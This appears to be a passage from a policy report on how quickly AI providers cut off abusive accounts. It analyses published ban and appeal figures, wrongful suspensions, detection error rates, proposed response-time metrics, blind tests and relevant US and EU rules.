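Moore and Clayton found that the lifetimes of ordinary phishing sites fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. Most of the times are short, but a few are extremely long. If μ is the average of the logarithms and σ their standard deviation,

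median = e^μ and average = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Their fitted values, μ = 3.009 and σ = 1.468, give a median of 20 hours and an average of 59. On this curve, the tenth of sites that are slowest to be removed account for 57% of phishing sites' total hours online, and the fastest half for only 7%. Dealing with the slowest tenth would therefore reduce total hours online far more than removing the fastest half instantly. The reduction in victims would be somewhat smaller than the reduction in hours, because a site collects the most victims on its first day.

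If AI providers' response times have a similar spread, the exponential assumption in the section on models overstates the protection against long tasks. With the same average of 58 hours, an exponential distribution leaves 0.3% of abusers with access after two weeks, while the curve fitted to the phishing sites leaves 2.8%, about nine times as many. The average doesn't show this difference, which is one reason to ask for percentiles.

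One cause of slow phishing site takedowns was that the specialist companies banks hired to find and remove the sites didn't share their lists with each other. CircleID (2008) reports that sites lasted about five days longer when the bank's own company was unaware of them, and two days longer when it learned of them after someone else had. On the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper (2009), the researchers called this one of the main reasons so many sites were missed. This is some evidence that warnings between AI companies would help too.

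The averages may leave out the slowest cases. Kim and colleagues could time only certificates that an authority had revoked. In Zhao and colleagues' larger and newer sample, authorities had revoked only 18% of the 11,797 certificates used to sign malware. Most were still in force, so 38 days greatly understates how long abused certificates usually last.

Kim and colleagues also estimated how many abused certificates nobody had detected, using a method that biologists use to count wild animals. They compared two lists of certificates known to have signed malware, one from the security company Symantec and one from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ certificates and p appear on both,

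estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / p

For example, two lists of 100 names that share 20 suggest a total of 500, though the lists contain only 180 different names. Kim and colleagues estimated that their two sources together had found about 36.5% of the abused certificates. The true share was probably lower, because security companies exchange samples, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too small. Using this method for AI accounts would require a second list compiled independently of the provider, such as a list of accounts that researchers had bought from merchants.

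## What providers publish, and the cost of wrongful cut-offs

Providers could use their logs to work out how quickly they cut off each abuser, but they mostly publish totals. Anthropic's totals are the most useful because twice a year it reports the numbers of accounts banned, appeals received and bans reversed. The last two columns below are calculated from its rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of bans |
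|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, so software presumably made most of the decisions. Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, while reversals rose 25-fold from a base of 1,700.

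Anthropic doesn't explain the jump in reversals. It may have made more mistakes or judged appeals more generously. It may also have banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove. A customer banned because Anthropic wrongly concluded they were in an unsupported country can prove the mistake with a document, but someone banned over a conversation has to argue about what they meant.

Neither 10.6% nor 0.37% is the share of bans that were wrong. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a scammer with 20 other accounts. The 0.37% is right only if every ban without a successful appeal was correct, but many innocent people probably don't appeal, especially if they had a free account and can switch to a competitor.

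If Anthropic's reviewers never make mistakes and everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, there were 42,000 wrongful bans in the first half of 2026. The number rises to about 1.2 million if the people who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did. This range leaves out reviewers' errors and any appeals still waiting for an answer. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says replies are taking longer than normal.

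### Why more bans needn't mean better protection

Anthropic publishes a single total for accounts banned for repeated misuse, for being opened in an unsupported location and for breaking its terms of service. The total therefore counts a student in Shanghai the same way as a member of an extortion group.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only cases with enough detail to study, so it can't show what share of all bans involved hacking. Unlike the ban totals, it breaks the accounts down by risk. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

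The definition of a ban may also have widened. In August 2025, as in its report for late 2024, Anthropic mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. The January 2026 edition added the company's consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported regions. This could explain part of the rise from 690,000 bans to 1.45 million, but not the later jump to 11.4 million, because the wording did not change again.

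A provider's total rises when there is more abuse and when the provider looks harder for it. It also rises when the provider acts faster, because an abuser who keeps coming back uses up one account in each cycle. With D for the time to cut-off and R for the return time, as before,

bans per abuser = length of the period / (D + R)

If an abuser takes an hour to return after each ban, they will be banned about 9 times in half a year when each cut-off takes 21 days, 174 times when it takes a day, and 2,172 times when it takes an hour. Unless readers know how long cut-offs take, they can't tell whether an eightfold rise in bans means eight times as many abusers or the same abusers with accounts that last about an eighth as long.

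### What other companies publish

No other large provider seems to publish a matching set of worldwide figures for bans, appeals and reversals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026. It also lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. The page has no worldwide total for bans or appeals, though it links to OpenAI's reports under EU law.

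In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued a user whom it accused of making child abuse images with Grok through several accounts under false names. According to Quartz (2026), the complaint gives totals of 52,222 accounts taken down and 73,604 reports to NCMEC so far that year. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) notes that these were the first enforcement numbers from xAI, and mentions no appeals, reversals or response times. xAI had a reason to look vigilant, because it was defending itself in other courts against claims that it was responsible for Grok's output.

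There is apparently no public ban total for Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI. The three companies publish long enforcement reports, but about other products. Google's EU report for the first half of 2025 covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. Microsoft reports on its search engine, Bing, and Maynard's dashboard of such reports lists Facebook and Instagram for Meta.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that AI companies have become less open in general. It scored 13 companies out of 100, and the average fell to about 41 from 58 the year before. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36, while xAI got 14. The index's questions and list of companies had both changed, which may explain part of the fall. How people use the models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed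 least about.

### Response times under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) does require companies to report some response times. Since February 2024, it has obliged online intermediaries to report on their content moderation at least once a year, according to the European Commission. The standard template, which companies first had to use by the end of February 2026, asks for the median response time to government orders and the time taken to act on notices from users, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

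These times are measured from when someone outside the company sends an order or a notice, so they leave out any earlier abuse. When a provider finds the abuse itself, there is no order or notice to measure from, and the DSA classes the case separately, as an "own-initiative" action. Most bans for hacking or resale are probably of this kind.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how the company calculates its medians. The company reports anything up to 30 minutes as "0 hours", which is too coarse to measure responses to the fastest key thieves, one of whom sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. For a broad category of violation, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received.

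That can make typical responses look much slower than they were. For example, users might send 10,000 reports of one kind, with a median response time of one hour, and five reports each of two other kinds, with medians of 100 and 200 hours. The published median for the category would be 100 hours, although OpenAI handled about half of all the reports within an hour. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions, so its suspension count includes people who never lost access.

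Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features that fall under the law, from May to December 2025. Its overview describes automatic detection, user reports and action against accounts, but the figures are in a separate spreadsheet. Anthropic says the EU's format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report doesn't cover the API, and OpenAI's list of covered services also omits its API, so the DSA figures are of little use for judging how either company responds to stolen API keys.

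A median may also leave out reports that nobody dealt with. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a 2025 test of OpenAI's European reporting form by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group submitted the reports through an account for an invented 13-year-old. The test was small and concerned harmful content rather than abusive accounts. But if a company calculates its median only from the reports it acted on, unanswered reports like these 19 don't make the median worse.

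OpenAI will soon have stricter duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" at the end of August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU (The Next Web, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search features on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. The law firm Pinsent Masons says OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Google reports on its designated services twice a year, so OpenAI will presumably have to do the same. Anthropic was well below the threshold in October 2025, though its user numbers may have grown a lot since.

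### Customers who lost access by mistake

On Friday 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the suspension email didn't specify which rule Belo had broken, and that Belo could appeal only through a Google Form. Employees lost access to Claude, along with their conversation histories and Claude's connections to their other software.

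NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* describes Belo's suspension as a false positive. Anthropic restored the accounts after about 15 hours, by which time a complaint on X from Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, was attracting wide attention. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can tell whether Anthropic would have restored them as quickly without the publicity.

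In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous user, alpinisme, describes a similar suspension that month of about 70 people at a farm technology company. It was still unresolved after a day and a half. No established outlet seems to have confirmed the story. Alpinisme says the company's API keys kept working, but its administrators could no longer see usage or bills. A thief with one of those keys could therefore have kept using it while the owner was locked out.

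Google's cut-offs in February 2026 are harder to classify. Google restricted users who had connected Antigravity, its AI coding platform, to outside software such as the open-source agent OpenClaw. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said this use was slowing the service for everybody else and Google needed "to quickly shut off access", according to VentureBeat. He acknowledged that some users hadn't known they were breaking the terms. On 27 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), Google restored access for everyone it had restricted for using outside tools, but kept the rule against using them.

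Those users had broken a rule, so Google hadn't made the kind of mistake Anthropic made with Belo. But an amnesty and an admission of error would both appear as reversals in a table like Anthropic's. Even a single case can be disputed. On Google's support forum, vrbarros reported in *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist* being suspended after installing only a browser extension that displayed the remaining quota. Google's representative replied that the system had flagged the account accurately, because the extension contacted Google's service in the background.

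### Why fast rules hit innocent customers

These cases don't show how common wrongful cut-offs are, but even an accurate rule can produce many. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and people are using 100 of them for serious hacking. An automatic rule that catches 99% of the hacking accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 99 hacking accounts and 9,999 innocent ones. If the provider banned every flagged account, about 99% of the bans would be wrong.

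Let b be the share of accounts that are abusive (the base rate), s the share of abusive accounts that the rule flags, and f the share of legitimate accounts that it flags. Then

share of bans that are correct = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The table keeps s at 99%:

| Legitimate accounts flagged (f) | Correct bans if 1 account in 10,000 is abusive | Correct bans if 1 account in 10 is abusive |
|---|---|---|
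| 1% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 99.9% |

A fairly crude rule against fake sign-ups, which may be very common, can still be right most of the time, but a rule against a rare offence has to be very precise to do as well. An overall error rate can hide this difference. Suppose a provider bans 11.4 million accounts. Of these, 11.3 million are banned as fake, with one mistake in a thousand, and the other 100,000 are banned for suspected hacking, with half of them mistakes. The overall error rate is only about 0.5%, but someone banned for suspected hacking, such as a security researcher, is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

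Acting sooner tends to raise f, because the decision is based on less evidence. A tester hired by a company to attack its own systems may look just like a criminal after one suspicious request, but after a day of requests, the choice of targets might be enough to tell them apart.

Frequent checks increase the number of wrongful flags. If a daily check wrongly flags 0.01% of legitimate users, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 1.8% of them at least once in half a year. In practice the mistakes probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as security researchers, so fewer customers would be wrongly flagged, but each would be flagged more often.

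When a provider suspends a whole organisation, one mistake can cut off everyone in it. If a rule wrongly flags 0.1% of users and a single flag suspends the whole company, a company with 60 users has about a 6% chance of losing access. Anthropic hasn't explained what triggered Belo's suspension, so this may not be what happened there.

A provider can have people check each flag before it acts, but that takes time. In the example with a million accounts, the rule flags 10,098 of them. If each check takes ten minutes, ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need 21 days to finish, and a hacker using the last account on the list would have access for three weeks.

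Whether to act before the review depends on the stakes. If a fraction p of flagged accounts are abusive, cutting them all off immediately is worthwhile when

p × harm prevented per abuser > (1 − p) × cost of each wrongful cut-off

When p is 1%, the harm prevented by a correct cut-off has to be at least 99 times the harm done by a wrongful one. Stopping someone who is building a biological weapon would easily prevent that much, but stopping a spammer almost certainly wouldn't.

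### Steps short of a ban

Providers can also reduce the harm their mistakes cause. If a wrongful suspension lasts one hour rather than the 15 hours Belo's lasted, and its harm grows in proportion to its length, suspending is worthwhile when the harm prevented is only about seven times the harm of a 15-hour wrongful suspension. Milder measures harm innocent customers less, but most also leave an abuser with more access.

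| Measure | What a legitimate customer loses | What an abuser can still do with the account |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Very little | Everything |
| Rate limit | Speed at busy times | Small tasks, including a single dangerous request |
| Switch to a weaker model | Quality | Whatever the weaker model can do |
| Temporary hold | All access until the review | Nothing until the review |
| Ban | All access unless an appeal succeeds | Nothing unless an appeal succeeds |

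In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI describes software that tracks each account's violations and automatically warns the user that the account may be terminated. After repeated misuse, OpenAI may disable one service or close the whole account. It can also terminate an account for a single egregious violation, such as uploading child abuse material. Human reviewers usually judge the individual violations that lead to termination, and also handle appeals. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole API account pass certain thresholds.

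Warnings suit customers who want to keep their accounts. The operator of an account pool can discard each account after its first warning, so a provider that always warns before banning allows a pool of 500 accounts at least 500 violations without a ban. When a key is stolen, the warning goes to its owner and helps only if the owner acts on it, which Permiso did not do in its test.

Rate limits work best against theft and bulk copying. Jet Night's supplier made about 62,500 calls an hour, at roughly $2 each. A limit of 1,000 calls an hour would have cut the victim's losses from about $125,000 an hour to $2,000. A fast-growing legitimate customer would hit the same limit, but could keep working while asking for a higher one. Rate limits would not have stopped Moonshot's accounts, which averaged about six exchanges a day.

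OpenAI has also tried switching suspicious users to a weaker model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, its coding tool, Codex, may send requests that look like hacking to GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, adds that repeated flags can move all of an account's requests to that model. This lasts until the restriction lifts or the user resolves the flags through Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for legitimate security work. Vaughan points to dozens of complaints on Codex's GitHub page about mistaken flags. A wrongly flagged developer can still work, though less well, and an abuser loses only the difference in capability between the two models, as described in the section on switching.

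A temporary hold, like the ones OpenAI imposes after suspicious cybersecurity activity, gives the provider time to investigate. OpenAI admits in *Cybersecurity checks* that the system for its GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber models is still being tuned and may sometimes flag legitimate security work. Anthropic can put an organisation on hold for unusual activity while a member's own account stays in good standing. The member sees which organisation is on hold and can request a review with one click, a clear improvement on the emails that confused the farm technology company's staff.

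Anthropic also reduces the damage from some bans by letting customers on its individual plans log in afterwards to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation.

A hold is better than a ban for an innocent customer only if somebody reviews it soon. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in half a year come to about 2,200 a day, which would require about 46 full-time reviewers at ten minutes per appeal. Anthropic doesn't give the usual waiting time in its ban totals or on its appeals page. OpenAI's and Anthropic's descriptions of these milder measures don't include the share of warned users who stop.

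## Metrics that would make response speed measurable

No law or standard seems to require an AI provider to publish how long it takes to cut off abusers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives the numbers of bans, appeals and reversals, but no times. The seven metrics below are this report's own proposals. Providers could calculate most of them from request logs and case files they already keep.

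| Metric | Formula | Data source | Main way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to cut-off | Last accepted request − first abusive request (median and 90th percentile for each kind of harm) | Request logs, case files | Start the clock at the first alert |
| Abusive output served | Total harmful answers delivered before cut-off, for each kind of harm | Request logs | Define "harmful" narrowly |
| Return | Median return time; actors seen again within 30 days ÷ actors cut off | Links between old and new accounts | Don't look for people who return |
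| Leaked-key response | Last accepted request − arrival of the report | Report inbox, key records | Count only reports that arrive automatically |
| Coverage | Requests checked ÷ all requests | Traffic logs | Count a trivial check |
| Found by outsiders | Cases an outsider reported first ÷ all cases | Case files | Make reporting difficult |
| Wrongful cut-offs | Mistakes found in a random sample ÷ size of the sample; median and 90th percentile of the time to restore access | Second review of the sample, appeal records | Let reviewers check their own decisions |

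### Choosing what to count

The 90th percentile is the time within which the provider has cut off nine in ten abusers. Providers should report it alongside the median because a few slow cases can account for most of the abuse, as they did with phishing sites. They need to report both separately for each kind of harm, because a response fast enough for one may be far too slow for another.

To find the first abusive request, an investigator has to search the account's history backward from the alert that exposed it. A provider that measures from the alert instead will report a much shorter response time. Deleted logs unintentionally shorten the reported time too. If a provider keeps requests for 30 days and catches someone who has been hacking for 90 days, the log shows only the last 30 days of abuse. Providers should therefore publish the share of cases in which the abuse had already started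 when the surviving log began.

Abandoned accounts, like those of the malware developer who used each one for a single conversation, also lower the median, so they need to be counted separately.

Response time alone doesn't measure how much an abuser obtained before being cut off, because some abusers send tens of thousands of requests a minute and others only a few a day. For stolen keys, the natural measure of that amount is the owner's loss at the provider's prices. For campaigns to copy a model, it is the number of exchanges, including harmless ones. Totals for different kinds of abuse shouldn't be combined, because one answer that helps somebody build a weapon would be lost among millions of spam messages.

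A low share of returning abusers is good news only if the provider can show that it would have recognised them, because a provider that never recognises a returning abuser will report that nobody came back. The metric also requires a 30-day wait after each ban, so a provider reporting on January to June has to leave out the bans from June or wait until the end of July.

For leaked keys, response time is measured from when somebody reports the key to the provider, whether through GitHub's automatic feed or by email. A key that nobody uses after the report counts as zero. Keys that still work at the end of the period must be included as "longer than" the time elapsed so far, because otherwise a provider could improve its median by ignoring difficult reports. Outsiders can check this metric without the provider's cooperation by reporting a key of their own and timing how long it keeps working,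 much as Leon did with deleted Google keys.

Measuring coverage takes two figures, the share of requests that an automated check examines individually and the share that the provider can compare with the rest of the customer's history. Under zero data retention, the first might be 100% and the second close to zero. The figures should come from the traffic itself, because a settings page can show a check as active when it isn't running. A coverage figure that included contractors' traffic would have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers.

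The share of cases found by outsiders is hard to interpret alone. It can fall because detection has improved or because nobody answers the reporting form. It also depends on how the provider counts cases that both it and an outsider notice. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* describes a change to the "proactive rate", the share of violations on Facebook and Instagram that Meta finds itself. If Meta's software noticed a post first and a user then reported it before Meta acted, the old method counted the post as found by Meta, while the new one counts it as reported by the user. The change barely affected Meta's figures, but a similar change could affect those of an AI provider with only a few dozen serious cases.

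Anthropic already publishes a similar breakdown for one kind of harm, child sexual abuse material. Of its 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images and 2,018 from a classifier designed to detect new ones. Listing hacking cases by how they were discovered would be no harder, though the results might make the company look worse.

Reviewing a random sample of cut-offs a second time can show how many were wrongful, but appeals can't. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* measures over-enforcement by "enforcement precision", which averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. If precision means the share of actions that were correct, about one in twelve was a mistake.

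An AI provider could estimate its own rate of mistaken bans by having reviewers recheck a random sample. If they rechecked 1,000 bans and found 90 mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 11%. At ten minutes a ban, the work would take one person about a month.

### Measuring the abuse that gets through

Video and social media companies have had the same problem for longer, and the largest ones now measure exposure as well as removals. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* introduced a metric that estimates the percentage of views going to videos that break YouTube's rules, based on reviewers' judgments of a random sample. In the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%.

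YouTube argues that removal times don't measure the effect on viewers. It compares a video that stays up for more than 24 hours but gets only 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. The second is removed sooner but probably does more harm.

Meta's *Prevalence* defines an almost identical measure:

prevalence = estimated views of violating content / estimated total views

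The main advantage over counting removals is that the sample comes from what people saw, so it includes violations that Meta's software missed. But sampling views also makes the measure sensitive to events outside the company's control. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events. Google's *Transparency Report* warns that YouTube's rate will rise whenever the rules expand to cover something new.

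An AI provider could estimate the share of its answers that help somebody break its rules. This is hard mainly because serious abuse is rare. If reviewers read n random answers and find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, they would have to read about three million answers without finding any. Meta has the same problem with terrorist propaganda, and may find too few examples to give more than an upper limit on how common it is.

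Meta reduces the problem by sampling more heavily where it expects violations, but this helps less with abuse that nobody suspects. Suppose a provider delivers a billion answers, 10 million of them to suspicious accounts, and reviewers read 10,000 answers from each group. If they find 200 harmful answers (2%) in the suspicious group and none in the other, the suspicious accounts received about 200,000 harmful answers. The other accounts could have received anything from none to about 300,000 (3/10,000 of 990 million), so most of the uncertainty is in the accounts that looked fine.

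Both companies' measures treat every view of a given kind of violation as equally harmful, which is tolerable for nudity but not for help with weapons. YouTube's measure also excludes spam, and Meta's excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, the part of its service most like a chatbot conversation. If AI providers sampled chatbot conversations, strangers would read innocent customers' messages, and there would be nothing to sample from customers with zero data retention.

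Meta's estimate of fake accounts may be a better model. Meta samples its monthly active users and labels each account as fake or real. An AI provider could review a random sample of whole accounts, which would catch abuse that looks harmless one request at a time. Reviewing a whole account intrudes more on that customer's privacy, but the provider would need to review far fewer customers.

### Abuse that nobody detects

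An abuser whom the provider never detects has no recorded time to cut-off, so every average leaves out the provider's worst failures. Better detection can therefore make a provider look worse. Suppose a provider catches 100 hackers in half a year, with a median time to cut-off of one day. It then builds a better detector, which finds another 150 who have each had access for 60 days. The median for all 250 is 60 days, which is 60 times the earlier figure even though the public is safer.

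A manager whose bonus depended on the median would have good reason not to build that detector, so the metrics need a check that doesn't rely on what the provider found.

### Planting accounts and keys

One check is a blind test, in which testers open accounts, start behaving like abusers, and record when they started and when the provider cut them off. A few senior people at the provider have to know about the test so that nobody calls the police, but the staff who investigate abuse must not know. The testers can keep the requests harmless by, for example, attacking a company they own.

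In a blind test, the testers know exactly when the abuse started and how many cases there were. Suppose they plant 30 accounts. The provider cuts off 18 within a day and six more within a week, and the other six still work when the test ends after 30 days.

| | All 30 planted accounts | Only the 24 that the provider detected |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to cut-off | Under a day | Under a day |
| 90th percentile | More than 30 days | Under a week |

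An ordinary report could include only the right-hand column. The left-hand column is uncertain because it is based on only 30 accounts. The provider detected 80% of them, but its true detection rate for accounts like these could plausibly be between 61% and 92%.

The main weakness of blind tests is that testers can imitate only the abuse they can think of, and a provider could get a good score by catching amateurs. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are on average more competent than the novices they represent, with competitive resources and strong incentives. Blind tests need the same condition. Blind tests could also extend the paper's ban evaluation, which measures how long a banned tester takes to get back in, by recording whether the provider recognises the tester afterwards.

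Testers can also plant keys with low spending limits. Entro and Permiso have already planted AWS keys. A provider's auditor could leak 40 keys in the same places and report a random half of them to the provider. The reported keys would show how fast the provider acts on a warning, and the rest would show whether it notices theft without one.

### Estimating the total from two lists

The other check is the two-list method that Kim and colleagues applied to abused certificates, which needs no fake abusers. Suppose a provider's software finds 60 abusers in a period, outside researchers find 40, and 12 are on both lists.

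The software found 12 of the researchers' 40 cases, or 30%. If the researchers' list is a fair sample of all abusers, the software found about 30% of all abusers. It found 60 cases, so the estimated total is 60 / 0.3 = 200.

The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different people, so about 112 abusers remain undetected. This estimate is rough because only 12 people are on both lists. A standard correction for small samples gives an estimated total of 191 abusers, with a 95% range from about 117 to 265.

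The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change an abuser's chance of being on the other. This assumption can fail in either direction. Careless abusers are easier for everybody to find, which makes the lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, there could be another 300 abusers so careful that neither the software nor the researchers could ever catch them. The lists would still contain 60 and 40 names, with 12 on both, and the estimate would still be 200 when the true number was 500.

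Tips from outside researchers cause a similar error. After All Eyes on Wagner reported the Central African propagandist, Anthropic built automatic checks for similar behaviour. If those checks find more people whom the same researchers already know about, the two lists overlap more because one helped produce the other.

Fast bans have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Once the provider has removed a propagandist, researchers have less chance to notice the person's posts, so the overlap between the lists shrinks. The estimate is also too high when each list covers mostly one kind of abuse. A provider's software might find mostly key thieves while outsiders find mostly propaganda, and both lists could be thorough yet have no names in common. Separate estimates for each kind of abuse would help.

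The lists also have to use the same unit. If the provider lists accounts and the researchers list people, someone has to match the accounts to the people. Missing half the matches would reduce the overlap from 12 to 6 and double the estimate to 400.

Planted accounts avoid most of these problems, because the testers' list is complete and the provider did not help make it. But they measure how well the provider detects imitation abusers, whereas the two lists contain real ones. Similar detection rates from the two methods would justify some confidence in both.

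### A good report from a bad half-year

Even with accurate figures, a provider can publish a page that points in the wrong direction. The page below is invented.

| Published figure | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Median time to cut-off | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 90th percentile | 10 days | 1 hour |
| Cases found by outsiders | 4% | 1% |
| Seen again within 30 days | 10% | 5% |
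| Wrongful cut-offs | 1% | 0.5% |

Every line seems to show progress because the provider has combined fake sign-ups, which did no harm before their removal, with serious hacking. In the first half-year, it banned 800 fake accounts after six hours each and 200 hackers after ten days each. In the second, a new sign-up check caught 9,700 fake accounts within an hour, and the provider banned 300 hackers after 20 days each. Suppose there were no other hackers and each received 50 harmful answers a day.

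| Hacking only | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers banned | 200 | 300 |
| Time to cut-off | 10 days | 20 days |
| Harmful answers served | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Cases found by outsiders | 20% | 33% |
| Seen again within 30 days | 30% | 50% |

Harmful output tripled while the median time to cut-off fell by five-sixths. The 90th percentile, which usually exposes slow cases, improved even more than the median because hackers' share of all bans had fallen from 20% to 3%. The number of innocent people who lost access also rose, from 10 to 50, although the rate halved.

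The totals could mislead without anyone at this company having lied. The sign-up check was a sensible improvement, and its effect on the totals outweighed everything else. Either splitting the figures by kind of harm or publishing the number of harmful answers served would have revealed the problem. But a provider that chooses its own categories could still hide the hackers in a broad group called "platform abuse", so every provider would have to use the same categories.

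### Whether publication would help abusers

The obvious objection to publishing these metrics is that abusers could use them too. If a provider reports that hackers keep access for a median of nine days, someone who needs five days knows they will probably finish before being cut off. Abusers could also compare figures to choose a provider, then use a detailed breakdown of coverage to choose among its products.

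The risk of helping abusers is a serious objection to publishing some of the metrics, but it applies less to experienced abusers. An abuser who loses accounts every day can work out from their own records how long accounts last, which customers, regulators and newcomers to crime can't do. Publishing a median would therefore tell the most capable abusers little new, though it could help the newcomers.

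Delaying publication by six months, for example, would reduce that help because the provider may have changed its checks by then. The figures would still show whether the provider is improving. Providers could also publish ranges, such as "under an hour", "an hour to a day", "a day to a week" and "over a week", but the ranges have to be narrow enough to show the failures that matter. In the invented report, the hackers' time to cut-off doubled from ten days to 20, and both would count as "over a week".

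Providers could share the most sensitive figures, such as coverage for each product, only with auditors. Social media companies have used outside reviewers before. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an opinion from the accounting firm EY that Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects". Analysis Group's *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021) describes a review by Arnold Barnett, a professor whom Google hired. Barnett read internal documents, interviewed Google's data scientists and called the method "thoroughly sensible".

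Barnett worked from summary data, however, and even a good method can produce a wrong number from bad data. EY's audit tested whether Meta's figures met Meta's own criteria. The invented report would have passed the same kind of audit in full. Somebody also has to judge whether the metrics are the right ones, as an outside advisory group did for Facebook. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the group found prevalence and two other metrics reasonable but wanted the company to be more open about how it finds violations.

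Providers may also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. Publishing a slow time to cut-off would embarrass a provider in front of its customers, while a competitor that published nothing would avoid this. That is an argument for requiring every large provider to publish the same figures at the same time.

### What laws and voluntary codes ask for

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models. The California law requires developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). A company could describe its account bans in the framework or the report, but the law doesn't require it to disclose how long it takes to cut off an abusive account.

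The incident reports cover only extreme cases. California's reports, for example, cover deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by a model that has escaped its developer's control, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if it involves contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The theft that supplied Jet Night cost nearly $1 million, about a thousandth of the financial threshold.

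New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that took six months to notice an incident and two days to report it would meet both.

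New York's report form comes slightly closer to measuring response speed. According to IRMI, the form includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The state could at least calculate the time between the incident and the report, but it would not know when the developer first noticed the problem or when it ended the abuser's access.

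New York could ask for more without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the amended act gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, but it is uncertain whether that power covers routine figures on banned accounts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final law omits the outside audits in earlier drafts, so the regulator would have to find its own way to check the figures.

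Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers of the most advanced models should keep monitoring risks after release and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These deadlines also start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The Digital Services Act separately covers some response times, but only from when an order or notice arrives.

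The US standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Of these documents, it is the closest in subject because it advises developers to look for misuse after release, respond to it, and be open about how they manage the risk. But it lets each developer decide how fast to respond.

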